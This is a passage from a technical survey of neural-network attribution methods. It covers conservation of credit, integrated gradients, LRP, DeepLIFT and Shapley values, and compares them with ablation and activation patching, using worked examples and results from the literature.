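The last two rows apply directly to smooth functions. For ReLU networks, symmetric monotonicity must either be stated without derivatives or be combined with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity. The rule for powers applies to these networks indirectly, because replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation gives credits that approach those of the original network as the approximation improves, except where the path runs along kinks.

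These conditions distinguish integrated gradients from the Shapley value. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), with a zero reference, the Shapley value gives each input half of the output, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) at (4, 1), integrated gradients gives 1.6 and 0.4, in proportion to the inputs. DeepLIFT gives the same values, but the Shapley value does not. Proportionality requires this split even if no unit in the network computes the sum.

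Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems at first more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best. They also can't use their theorems to settle whether attributions should depend on a network's wiring, because they define an attribution method as a function of the input, the reference and the function computed. This definition builds in implementation invariance, so it excludes methods that use the wiring before the axioms apply.

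## What a conserved total says about causal influence

People who use attributions usually want to know which inputs the output depends on. Conservation answers this in one special case, but otherwise it constrains only sums of credits.

### What conservation guarantees

A method that conserves credit from a reference gives its users four guarantees:

- No credit appears or disappears between the output and the inputs, as long as one counts any share that goes to biases.
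- Every cut through the network carries the same total, so the credits of a hidden unit and a pixel are shares of the same amount.
- Users can add up the credits in a group. If the pixels of a dog sum to 6 and the background sums to 2, splitting the dog into head and body leaves both figures unchanged.
- If only one input differs from the reference, it receives the whole change in the output.

When only one input differs from its reference value, conservation makes that input's credit equal its ablation effect, provided that inputs at their reference values get no credit. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Shapley values all meet this condition. The two quantities match because resetting the changed input restores the full reference input. When two inputs differ, conservation fixes only the sum of their credits, so any excess credit for one reduces the other's by the same amount.

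### An input that never matters

An input influences the output if a different value of that input would have changed the output. Unless nothing else differs between x and x′, neither f(x) nor f(x′) is the output we need for this comparison, so we have to run the network again. This is the main argument for trusting only interventions. The following network illustrates it:

- a = ReLU(x₁)
- b = ReLU(x₁)
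- c = ReLU(x₂)
- y = ReLU(a − b + c)

The units a and b are always equal, so they cancel, and y equals ReLU(x₂) whatever x₁ is. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, with all references at 0, the output is 1. The methods divide it as follows:

| Method | a | b | c | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z-plus | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
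| Gamma, γ = 1 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ablation effect | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the credits for the hidden units sum to 1, and so do the credits for the inputs. Yet the credit for x₁ ranges from 0 to 0.5, even though x₁ never affects the output.

Z-plus ignores the negative contribution of b, so nothing cancels the credit that x₁ receives through a. RevealCancel includes b but uses different multipliers for positive and negative contributions. The positive contributions sum to 2 and raise the output by 2 if they are added first and by 1 if they are added second, an average of 1.5, so their multiplier is 0.75. The negative contribution has an average effect of −0.5 and a multiplier of 0.5. Since x₁ contributes 1 to the positive total and −1 to the negative total, its attribution is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

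Shapley Flow's 0.75 is an average over four update orders. If x₂ has already updated, switching a on raises the output by 1, whether or not b is on. If x₂ hasn't updated, switching a on raises the output by 1 before b updates and by 0 afterwards. Each case covers two orders, so the increase is 1 in three orders and 0 in one, which averages to 0.75.

The error can be much larger. With 99 copies each of a and b, z-plus would credit x₁ with 0.99 and x₂ with 0.01, although x₂ alone determines the output. RevealCancel would credit x₁ with 0.495.

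The Rescale rule passes this test, but it can give nonzero credit to inputs that never affect the output. The networks f and g from the discussion of implementation invariance compute the same function, so a network that returns f − g outputs 0 for every input. At (3, 1), the Rescale rule gives x₁ a credit of 1.5 in f and 2 in g, so in f − g it gives x₁ a credit of −0.5 and x₂ a credit of 0.5. These credits sum to 0, as completeness requires.

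### Why dependence does not chain

In the cancelling network, a depends on x₁ and y depends on a, but y doesn't depend on x₁. Philosophers have long discussed such cases because in 1973 David Lewis defined causation as a chain of dependences. On his definition, if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C.

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, argues against this with two stories from the literature:

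- A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder didn't cause the survival.
- A dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he pushes the detonator with his left. The bite caused the left-handed push and the push caused the explosion, but the bite didn't cause the explosion.

Dependence fails for different reasons in these stories. In the boulder story, the rock both endangers and warns the hiker, and these effects cancel, as a and b do. The dog story has only one route, so nothing can cancel. The bite changes how the terrorist pushes the button, but the explosion depends only on whether he pushes it. Hitchcock calls this a failure of composition.

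Hitchcock's equations for the dog story are P = 1 + D for the push and E = min(P, 1) for the explosion, where D is 1 if the dog bites and 0 if not. A single unit with a bias of 1 and an activation function that caps its output at 1 computes both. At D = 1, LRP-0 divides the output of 1 equally between the bite and the bias, so the bite gets 0.5 for an explosion that would have happened anyway. DeepLIFT with a reference of D = 0 assigns the bite 0, because the output is 1 with or without the bite. The one-input guarantee rules out this error for methods that compare two inputs, but not for methods that divide f(x) itself, such as LRP-0.

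Hitchcock replaces Lewis's chains with active routes. A route from cause to effect is active if changing the cause would change the effect while every variable on the other routes stays at its actual value. In the cancelling network, if we hold b at 1 and set x₁ to 0, a and y both fall to 0, so the route through a is active. The route through b is also active, because setting x₁ to 0 while holding a at 1 raises y to 2. By this test x₁ is a cause of the output, although the output never depends on it. Hitchcock notes that people sometimes judge individual routes and sometimes the net effect of all routes. A credit of 0 for x₁ describes the net effect, while the opposite credits of a and b describe the routes.

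But according to Hitchcock, a model must also leave out possibilities that we consider too remote. No input to the network makes a equal 0 while b equals 1, so one could call that state too remote and replace a − b with a single variable that is always 0, which removes the active routes. Anyone who ablates hidden units faces the same choice, because the ablation may create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle. Setting both to their averages puts them at the circle's centre, which no input could do.

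Treating causation as transitive also makes too many things count as causes. *Transitivity and the Ontology of Causation* (Unwin, 2010) argues that it becomes hard to avoid concluding that everything causes everything else, because separate causal chains often pass through the same event. In a fully connected network, chains from every input pass through every hidden unit.

Signed credit avoids part of this problem. "Has an effect on" is a yes-or-no relation, so chaining it can't show that two effects cancel. LRP-0 and the Rescale rule chain signed numbers, and in the cancelling network the credits of 1 and −1 sum to 0. The z-plus rule loses the sign, which conservation doesn't require a rule to keep.

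### Is relevance what causation transfers?

Some philosophers think causation involves more than dependence. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* distinguishes dependence from "production", in which one event helps to bring about another. Wesley Salmon proposed that a cause transfers a conserved quantity to its effect. Mueller finds this proposal appealing and suggests that in recurrent networks the quantity could be related to the state passed from one time step to the next, but asks what it could be in a transformer.

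Relevance is conserved by definition, but it isn't part of the network's computation. The analyst calculates it afterwards, from the output backwards. The amount on the connection from x₁ to a is 1 under LRP-0 and 0.5 under z-plus, although the network did the same thing in both cases. If relevance were the quantity that a cause transfers to its effect, there would be a fact about how much of it x₁ transferred, and conservation alone can't determine that amount.

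### When chains of dependence do hold

Mueller prefers to keep the counterfactual theory, since researchers can rerun a neural network under any intervention. Mueller also prefers to treat each link in a causal graph as local unless evidence suggests otherwise. Measuring effects on a continuous scale instead of as yes or no doesn't restore chaining. A neuron may strongly affect a second neuron that strongly affects the output, yet have almost no effect on the output.

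Joseph Halpern has given two conditions that together guarantee that the dependence of B on A and of C on B carries over to C and A:

- For every value that B can take, some value of A produces it.
- B lies on every causal path from A to C.

Mueller expects these conditions to fail for most single neurons, because many neurons influence B at once and many paths bypass it. As an exception, Mueller suggests treating a transformer's entire residual vector (the running sum that its skip connections carry from layer to layer) as B. This would satisfy the second condition but not necessarily the first, so influence could still fail to carry through B. In the cancelling network, for example, every path from x₁ to y passes through the vector (a, b, c). The vector depends on x₁, and y depends on the vector, but y doesn't depend on x₁, because x₁ can change the vector only in a direction that doesn't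 affect y.

Non-transitive dependence affects which units researchers find. Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list. They found a feature in the fourth layer that promotes the next item, but no earlier features leading to it, because they kept only features that affected the final prediction. Mueller reran the analysis with that feature's activation as the target and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Mueller recommends keeping some units of this kind, but warns that keeping all local dependences would make the graph too large to read.

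### Why credits cannot equal ablation effects

In the cancelling network, the ablation effects happen to sum to the output. In general they don't, so no conserving method can reproduce them. Let f₁₁ be the output with two inputs switched on, f₁₀ and f₀₁ the outputs with only x₁ or only x₂ on, and f₀₀ the output at the reference. The ablation effects are f₁₁ − f₀₁ for x₁ and f₁₁ − f₁₀ for x₂. Their sum is

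(f₁₁ − f₀₁) + (f₁₁ − f₁₀) = (f₁₁ − f₀₀) + I, where I = f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀

The first term on the right is the total that conserved credit must match. The second, I, is the interaction between the inputs, and both credits can equal the ablation effects only if I = 0. If we instead start from the reference and switch each input on alone, the switch-on effects sum to (f₁₁ − f₀₀) − I.

| Function at (1, 1) | Change in output | I | Ablation effects | Switch-on effects | Shapley values |
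|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR x₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| exactly one of x₁, x₂ | 0 | −2 | −1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

The ablation effects sum to 0 for OR and 2 for AND, while the output changes by 1 in both cases. With two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of the ablation effect and the switch-on effect, so the interaction cancels and the credits sum to 1. But each credit is ½, and neither intervention changes the output of OR or AND by that amount. The credits are also the same for both functions, although removing one input reduces the output of AND to 0 and leaves that of OR unchanged.

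This counts against reading a conserved credit as an ablation effect, but it doesn't show that one-at-a-time ablation is the better measure of causation. If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment and either would have broken it alone, ablating one throw changes nothing, yet Mueller calls it uncomfortable to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle. Hitchcock's basic test also finds no active route here, but his weaker test lets us set other variables to new values as long as this doesn't disturb the effect or the route. In the OR example, we can switch off x₂ without changing the output, and then the output depends on x₁. The same holds with the inputs swapped, so both count as causes, as they do for AND. This agrees with the conserved credits, which give each input a positive share in both functions.

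Mueller's remedy for neural networks is to ablate active units and also activate inactive ones. Ablation finds the inputs of an AND gate, and activation finds those of an OR gate. Searching over sets of units would find more, but the number of sets grows too quickly to test them all.

Researchers have found a related case in language models, where backup attention heads take over when another head is ablated. Ablating the main head reveals its role, but ablating the backup head has no effect unless the main head is already gone. Mueller concedes that nobody has yet demonstrated a case in a large language model where both causes act at once, as in the OR example. Similar units usually add to each other's effects, so each still has an effect of its own.

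### Effects along two paths

The same interaction arises when one input reaches the output along two paths. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines the two effects so that they apply to nonlinear models without holding the intermediate variable constant at an arbitrary value. Suppose x affects y directly and through a mediator m, and write Y(x, m) for the output. As *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), an information-theoretic paper with the same main title, restates them, the definitions relative to a reference x′ are:

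- Natural direct effect: Y(x, m(x′)) − Y(x′, m(x′))
- Natural indirect effect: Y(x′, m(x)) − Y(x′, m(x′))

In a linear model these are the usual path coefficients multiplied by the change in x, and they sum to the total effect. In a nonlinear model their sum can differ from the total effect by the interaction between the paths. This happened in the earlier OR and AND examples where x₂ copies x₁, because the two effects there are the switch-on effects in the table above.

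One can make the parts add up by measuring one path from the reference and the other from the actual state. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) gives both versions:

- Total effect = [Y(x, m(x)) − Y(x′, m(x))] + [Y(x′, m(x)) − Y(x′, m(x′))]
- Total effect = [Y(x, m(x)) − Y(x, m(x′))] + [Y(x, m(x′)) − Y(x′, m(x′))]

The indirect path changes first in the upper version, and the direct path changes first in the lower version. Each sum is exact because the middle terms cancel. The path that changes second gets the whole effect of 1 for AND, while the path that changes first gets it for OR. Shapley Flow averages the two versions, which gives each path ½.

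Path effects can each correspond to an intervention and also add up to the total, but only after one chooses an order, which the network's equations don't supply. Averaging over orders removes the need to choose one, but the average is no longer the result of any single intervention.

### Completeness and local behaviour

Two impossibility theorems concern a different intervention, a small change to an input instead of its replacement by a reference value.

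Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, study piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU networks, in which each piece has the form w · x + b. They call a method **weakly dependent** on the input if its credits depend on the input only through the w and b of the piece it falls in. The gradient has this property. They prove that in general no method that assigns one number per input feature can be both complete and weakly dependent.

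If completeness means that the credits sum to the output, credits that are constant on a piece can't be complete unless every weight is zero, because their sum stays constant while the output varies. Srinivas and Fleuret prove a more general result. They call a method complete if some fixed formula can recover f(x) from the credits and x. With D inputs, each piece has D + 1 parameters but only D credits, so two different pieces must share the same credits, and no formula can recover both outputs throughout a region.

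That step requires the credits to vary continuously with the parameters, a condition the paper doesn't state. Otherwise, one could store two parameters in a single credit by interleaving their decimal digits. The paper does list exceptions for the version with a reference: networks without biases, linear models, and cases where the input and the reference lie on the same piece. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, the gradient is weakly dependent, and multiplying it by x and summing gives the output.

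They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. From a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients credits x₁ with 2.5 and x₂ with 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), but x₁ with 10 and x₂ with 6 at (4, 4). The slope is 3 in x₁ and 1 in x₂ at both points, so they find it counter-intuitive that x₂ gets more credit at (1.5, 1.5).

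The ranking makes sense if one asks about removal. The function above jumps to 0 when only one input exceeds 1, which no ReLU network does, but this network agrees with it in the two regions that matter:

f = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2ReLU(x₂ − 1)

Integrated gradients gives the same credits as before, and they exactly equal the ablation effects. Setting x₁ to zero at (1.5, 1.5) lowers the output by 2.5, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3.5. The slopes correctly measure a different quantity, the effect of a small change.

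Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by also crediting the biases, using the identity that accounted for the credit missing from gradient × input. In each linear piece, the gradient and the bias credits are constant, and together with the input they recover the output. But this method needs a separate number for every bias in the network, and they acknowledge that adding these numbers into one heatmap brings the conflict back.

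### When credits are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, reach a stronger conclusion, in a paper that Bilodeau and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They ask whether someone who sees only the credits can tell how the model behaves when one input varies within a distance δ of its actual value. Their theorem has four conditions:

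- The credits are complete. They sum to f(x) minus the average output over a baseline distribution, which may be a single reference.
- The method is linear in a limited sense. If f is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone.
- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood of radius δ.
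- The class of possible models is rich enough. It contains every continuous function that has the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet the conditions on the method, and ReLU networks of moderate size meet the one on models if the behaviour in question is itself piecewise linear. ("Complete" has another meaning in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), where it describes a ranking of features instead of a sum.)

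Take any two behaviours near x, such as rising and falling, and any test that decides between them from the credits. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the test correctly accepts that behaviour. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with the second, that the test correctly rejects the first. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

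specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip that ignores the model achieves equality.

An input's credit under completeness does not determine how a small change in that input affects the output. Consider two models with a single input x, which has a value of 1 and a reference of 0. The first model is −2x. The second equals x above 0.9 and, below that, follows a straight line from 3 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.9. Each model's output is 2 lower at x = 1 than at the reference, so completeness requires a credit of −2 in both. But near x = 1, raising the input lowers the first model's output and raises the second's. We can give the input any credit by changing a model only far from x = 1, which leaves its behaviour near that point the same.

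In this example, too, the credit equals the exact ablation effect. Replacing the input with 0 and rerunning each model would also give an effect of −2 for both, so ablation couldn't tell the models apart either. The theorem therefore shows that comparing an input with a distant reference, by credit or by ablation, doesn't determine how the model behaves near that input. It doesn't show that interventions succeed where conserved credits fail.

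The theorem treats a method as a function of f, the baseline and x, so it doesn't cover methods that also depend on how the network computes f. But the example extends to DeepLIFT, which is one of those methods. If we build the two models as ReLU networks, summation-to-delta again forces a credit of −2. LRP-0 with the bias counted avoids this because it equals gradient × input on ReLU networks and so follows the local slope, but its credits don't sum to the change in the output.

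Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages, which responds to a defender of attribution who objects that the theorem concerns the worst model in the class and that training might rarely produce such models. They consider the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the baseline lies between ½ and 1, the credit and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models.

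The condition as printed is too weak to guarantee the bounds. With n = 2 and a single reference of 0.9, the signs differ for only about 1 percent of the models. The bounds hold if the baseline also averages zero. This correction supports the paper's general point, since a reference close to the input makes the credit a better guide to local behaviour. But the corrected result covers only a family of simple polynomials, and we can infer little from it about which networks training produces.

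They contrast complete methods with the plain gradient, which they claim always shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. This is true for a single model if the neighbourhood can be chosen to suit it, or for a class of models whose slopes change at a limited rate. It is not true for a rich class and a fixed neighbourhood, because the class contains models that are flat at x and bend sharply just beyond it, and their gradient at x is the same as that of a constant model.

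One study of clinical trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. If a criterion is either in force or not, it can't vary continuously, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but the inference is still unsafe. In the last row of the table of two-input functions, both Shapley values are 0, yet removing either input changes the output from 0 to 1.

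Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether an output responds to one input within a distance δ, one can evaluate the model at n random points in that range. Suppose the output never changes faster than L times the input, and a response counts if it reaches ε. They give a test that never reports a response where there is none, and detects a real one with probability

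1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

This approaches 1 as n grows, without any theory of credit. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, detecting a 1 percent change in the output with over 90 percent probability takes an estimated 20,000 evaluations.

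## Experiments that compare conserved credit with interventions

Small examples show that conserved credits can disagree with interventions, but not how often this happens in trained networks. To find out, researchers have changed a network's weights, inputs or hidden activations and compared the results with the credits. Experiments up to about 2022 mostly used image classifiers. Since 2025, the main comparisons have used language models and replaced hidden activations instead of pixels.

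### Randomizing the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random values, starting at the output and working down, and compared each method's credits before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to more than 95 percent accuracy on them, and compared its credits with those of a network trained on the true labels. They used Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and small networks that classify digits and pictures of clothing.

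The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, gave almost the same maps however many layers were randomized. Gradient × input and integrated gradients both multiply by the input, so a bird's outline remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers were randomized. But the rank correlation between their signed credits before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

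None of this is evidence for or against completeness. Integrated gradients is complete on a random network as well as on a trained one, and a rank correlation does not depend on the sum of the attributions.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the tests to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, using 200 validation images for each of three networks: VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. With LRP's z-plus rule, randomizing the upper layers barely changed the maps, and the maps hardly depended on the class. For one photograph, VGG-16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical once scaled to the same range. DeepLIFT and LRP-0 did not have this problem.

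### How non-negative shares erase the upper layers

The z-plus result follows from the matrix of shares for each layer, which has a column for each unit above. Conservation makes each column sum to one, and under z-plus no entry is negative.

Suppose there are two units. The first passes 0.8 of its relevance to input 1 and 0.2 to input 2, while the second passes 0.3 to input 1 and 0.7 to input 2. The total relevance is 1 in both of the following cases, but the first unit holds all of it in case A and the second unit holds all of it in case B.

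| Layers passed | Case A | Case B | Difference in first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 10, all with the same shares | 0.600 and 0.400 | 0.599 and 0.401 | 0.001 |

The difference halves at each layer because half of the relevance goes to the same place regardless of which unit holds it. Both units pass at least 0.3 of their relevance to the first input and at least 0.2 to the second, an overlap of 0.5. In general, if every pair of units in a layer has an overlap of at least s, the layer shrinks the difference between two relevance vectors with the same total to at most 1 − s times its size. If s stays above some positive value at every layer, the difference shrinks exponentially with depth.

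In the limit, all columns of the product of the matrices are the same vector c, so

A₁A₂⋯A_L R = c · Σₖ Rₖ

where A₁ is the matrix nearest the input and R is the relevance at the top. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one. The vector c comes almost entirely from the layers near the input, and the only thing the upper layers contribute is the total. Conservation therefore holds exactly while the division among the pixels ignores the upper layers.

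Sixt and colleagues prove a more general theorem that doesn't need the columns to sum to one. Multiplying by a non-negative matrix replaces the columns with non-negative combinations of them, so the new columns stay inside a cone that narrows at each step. The theorem assumes an infinite sequence of matrices that approaches a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Real networks have finitely many layers. In a convolutional network, distant units also share no inputs, so the maps first converge locally.

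They therefore measured the convergence directly. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random vectors, passed these down, and computed the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every backward method with modified rules except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, although alpha-beta with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. On the six-layer network, the median similarity for z-plus differed from 1 by less than one millionth.

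Negative shares can prevent the collapse without breaking conservation. If one of the two units above passes on shares of 2 and −1, and the other passes on −1 and 2, each column still sums to one. Cases A and B become (2, −1) and (−1, 2) after one layer and (5, −4) and (−4, 5) after two, so the difference between them grows. But this produces the large cancelling numbers that z-plus was meant to avoid. Negative shares also don't always prevent the collapse, since alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1 converged too.

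DeepLIFT passed because its rule for weighted sums lets positive and negative credit mix. A negative weight reverses the sign of the credit. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, the positive and negative parts became two separate chains and the method converged, as their theory predicted. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between methods because it changes one part of a single method.

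They also tested the common practice of using LRP-0 in the final dense layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers below. On VGG-16, the final layers could then make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker, but couldn't change the details within a region. On ResNet-50, the combination didn't solve the problem.

### The reply from the method's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomization. Several of them had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation. They ran an occlusion test on three ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 images. For each method, they replaced the 30 highest-credit patches one after another with patches from a blurred copy of the image, and measured how fast the class score fell. Guided backpropagation, which had done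 worst under randomization, and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

Part of their explanation is that the randomization tests reward noise. A common measure of how alike two maps are is the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the index is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient-based methods have an advantage that has nothing to do with explaining the network.

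Randomizing the upper layers also preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on it whatever the upper layers are, and a good method gives the pixel no credit before or after randomization. Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times larger. When random weights give the stronger group a positive weighted sum, the weaker group's sum exceeds it in at most about 3 percent of draws. In a residual network, the skip connections carry much of the signal past a randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so the credits should have stayed similar too.

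They conclude that randomization can show whether credits change with the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods whose credits do change. This is convincing, but the finding about z-plus still largely holds. The cosine test changes only the relevance vectors, so it doesn't involve the network's behaviour. Nearly identical maps for a cat and a spaniel would be correct only if the same pixels supported both classes in the same proportions.

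The occlusion results don't favour conservation either. Guided backpropagation has no conservation rule, yet it beat integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness. This is possibly because most ImageNet photographs contain a single class of object, as Sixt and colleagues point out. A map that highlights the object regardless of which class it is meant to explain can then do well when one covers the highlighted patches.

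### Removing subsets of every size

Covering patches in order of credit tests only their ranking. Ancona and colleagues proposed a property that concerns the size of the credits. A method satisfies **Sensitivity-n** if, for every set S of n inputs,

Σ_{i∈S} Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with the inputs in S at the reference)

With n = 1, the property requires each input's credit to equal its ablation effect. When n is the total number of inputs, the property is completeness. For example, let f = x₁x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero reference. Integrated gradients assigns credits of ½, ½ and 1, which sum to the output of 2.

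| Inputs removed | Sum of credits | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1.5 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

The two sides are guaranteed to agree only in the last row. They also agree for x₃ alone and for x₁ and x₂ together, because neither set splits the interacting pair.

No method can satisfy the property for every n on a nonlinear model, so Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each method approximated it. For 1,000 samples from each dataset and many values of n, they removed 100 random subsets of n input features and correlated the drop in the output with the summed credits of the removed features. They tested digit, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers and two networks that classify film reviews.

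One-at-a-time ablation did best for very small subsets, but its correlation fell steadily as the subsets grew. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation better captured the effects of larger subsets. In a related example with an image of a digit, removing pixels in the order ranked by ablation had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing them in the order ranked by integrated gradients did. On a shallow network trained on reviews, which behaved almost linearly, all methods agreed and nearly every correlation was close to 1. On Inception v3, the gradient-based methods were poor even at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the score.

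As in the earlier comparisons with leave-one-out effects, rescaling all the credits doesn't change the correlation. Adding the same constant to every credit doesn't change it either, for a fixed n. The results therefore show how well the relative differences between credits predict the effects of joint removal, but they don't test completeness.

### Relevance in place of gradients

Researchers studying language models can use a more natural intervention than blanking out pixels, called **activation patching**. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which of two people gives something to the other. Researchers run the model on the original prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from the other prompt, and measure the change in the output. The output is usually the difference between the model's scores for two possible next words. Apart from its sign, the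 change is an ablation effect with the second prompt as the reference.

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, which takes too long for a large model. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the derivative with the coefficient that layer-wise relevance propagation computes, which is a component's relevance per unit of activation. Both methods take two forward passes and one backward pass.

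They compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs and eight models. Each cell below gives the correlation for the derivative, then for relevance. The residual stream is the transformer's residual vector, and an MLP is one of its feed-forward blocks.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
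| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.728, 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

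Relevance does better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin. This is the best evidence so far that propagation rules can bring credits closer to the results of interventions. But all the prompts come from a few templates for a single task, and the estimates are much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model.

Conservation may not explain the method's success. Jafari and colleagues held the divisor of each normalization layer constant and passed relevance unchanged through the activation functions, but they used no special rule for attention. Ali and colleagues had shown that gradients through attention weights change the total relevance, so the method succeeded on networks where it didn't conserve relevance.

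Credit leaks in a second way because relevance patching multiplies a unit's coefficient by the difference between two activations, whereas the conservation proofs concern the coefficient times a single activation. Suppose the argument of a ReLU is −1 on the original prompt and 1 on the other, so its output rises from 0 to 1. If the output's coefficient is 1, the output gets a score of 1. But the ReLU is off on the original prompt and passes nothing back, so its argument gets a score of 0, although patching the argument alone would have the same effect as patching the output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also computes the coefficients on the prompt that receives the patch, but it patches in the opposite direction. In that direction, the ReLU in this example is on, and the argument's score is twice the output's. DeepLIFT would give both the same score because it uses both runs to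 compute an average slope of ½.

One rule that owes its existence to conservation is the half-rule, which halves the gradient through a product of two activations. Jafari and colleagues used it for Qwen2 and Gemma2, whose MLPs multiply two signals. Whether it agrees with an intervention depends on which component one patches:

- If a = 2 and b = 3, setting a to zero lowers the product ab by 6. The gradient gives a credit of 6 and the half-rule gives 3.
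- If a = 2h and b = 3h with h = 1, setting h to zero also lowers the product by 6. The gradient gives h a credit of 12 and the half-rule gives 6.

The half-rule assigns credit that matches the intervention for a unit that feeds both factors, but not for a unit that feeds only one. Conservation requires the rule in both cases, so conservation can't explain the match.

### Integrated gradients, relevance and second-order corrections

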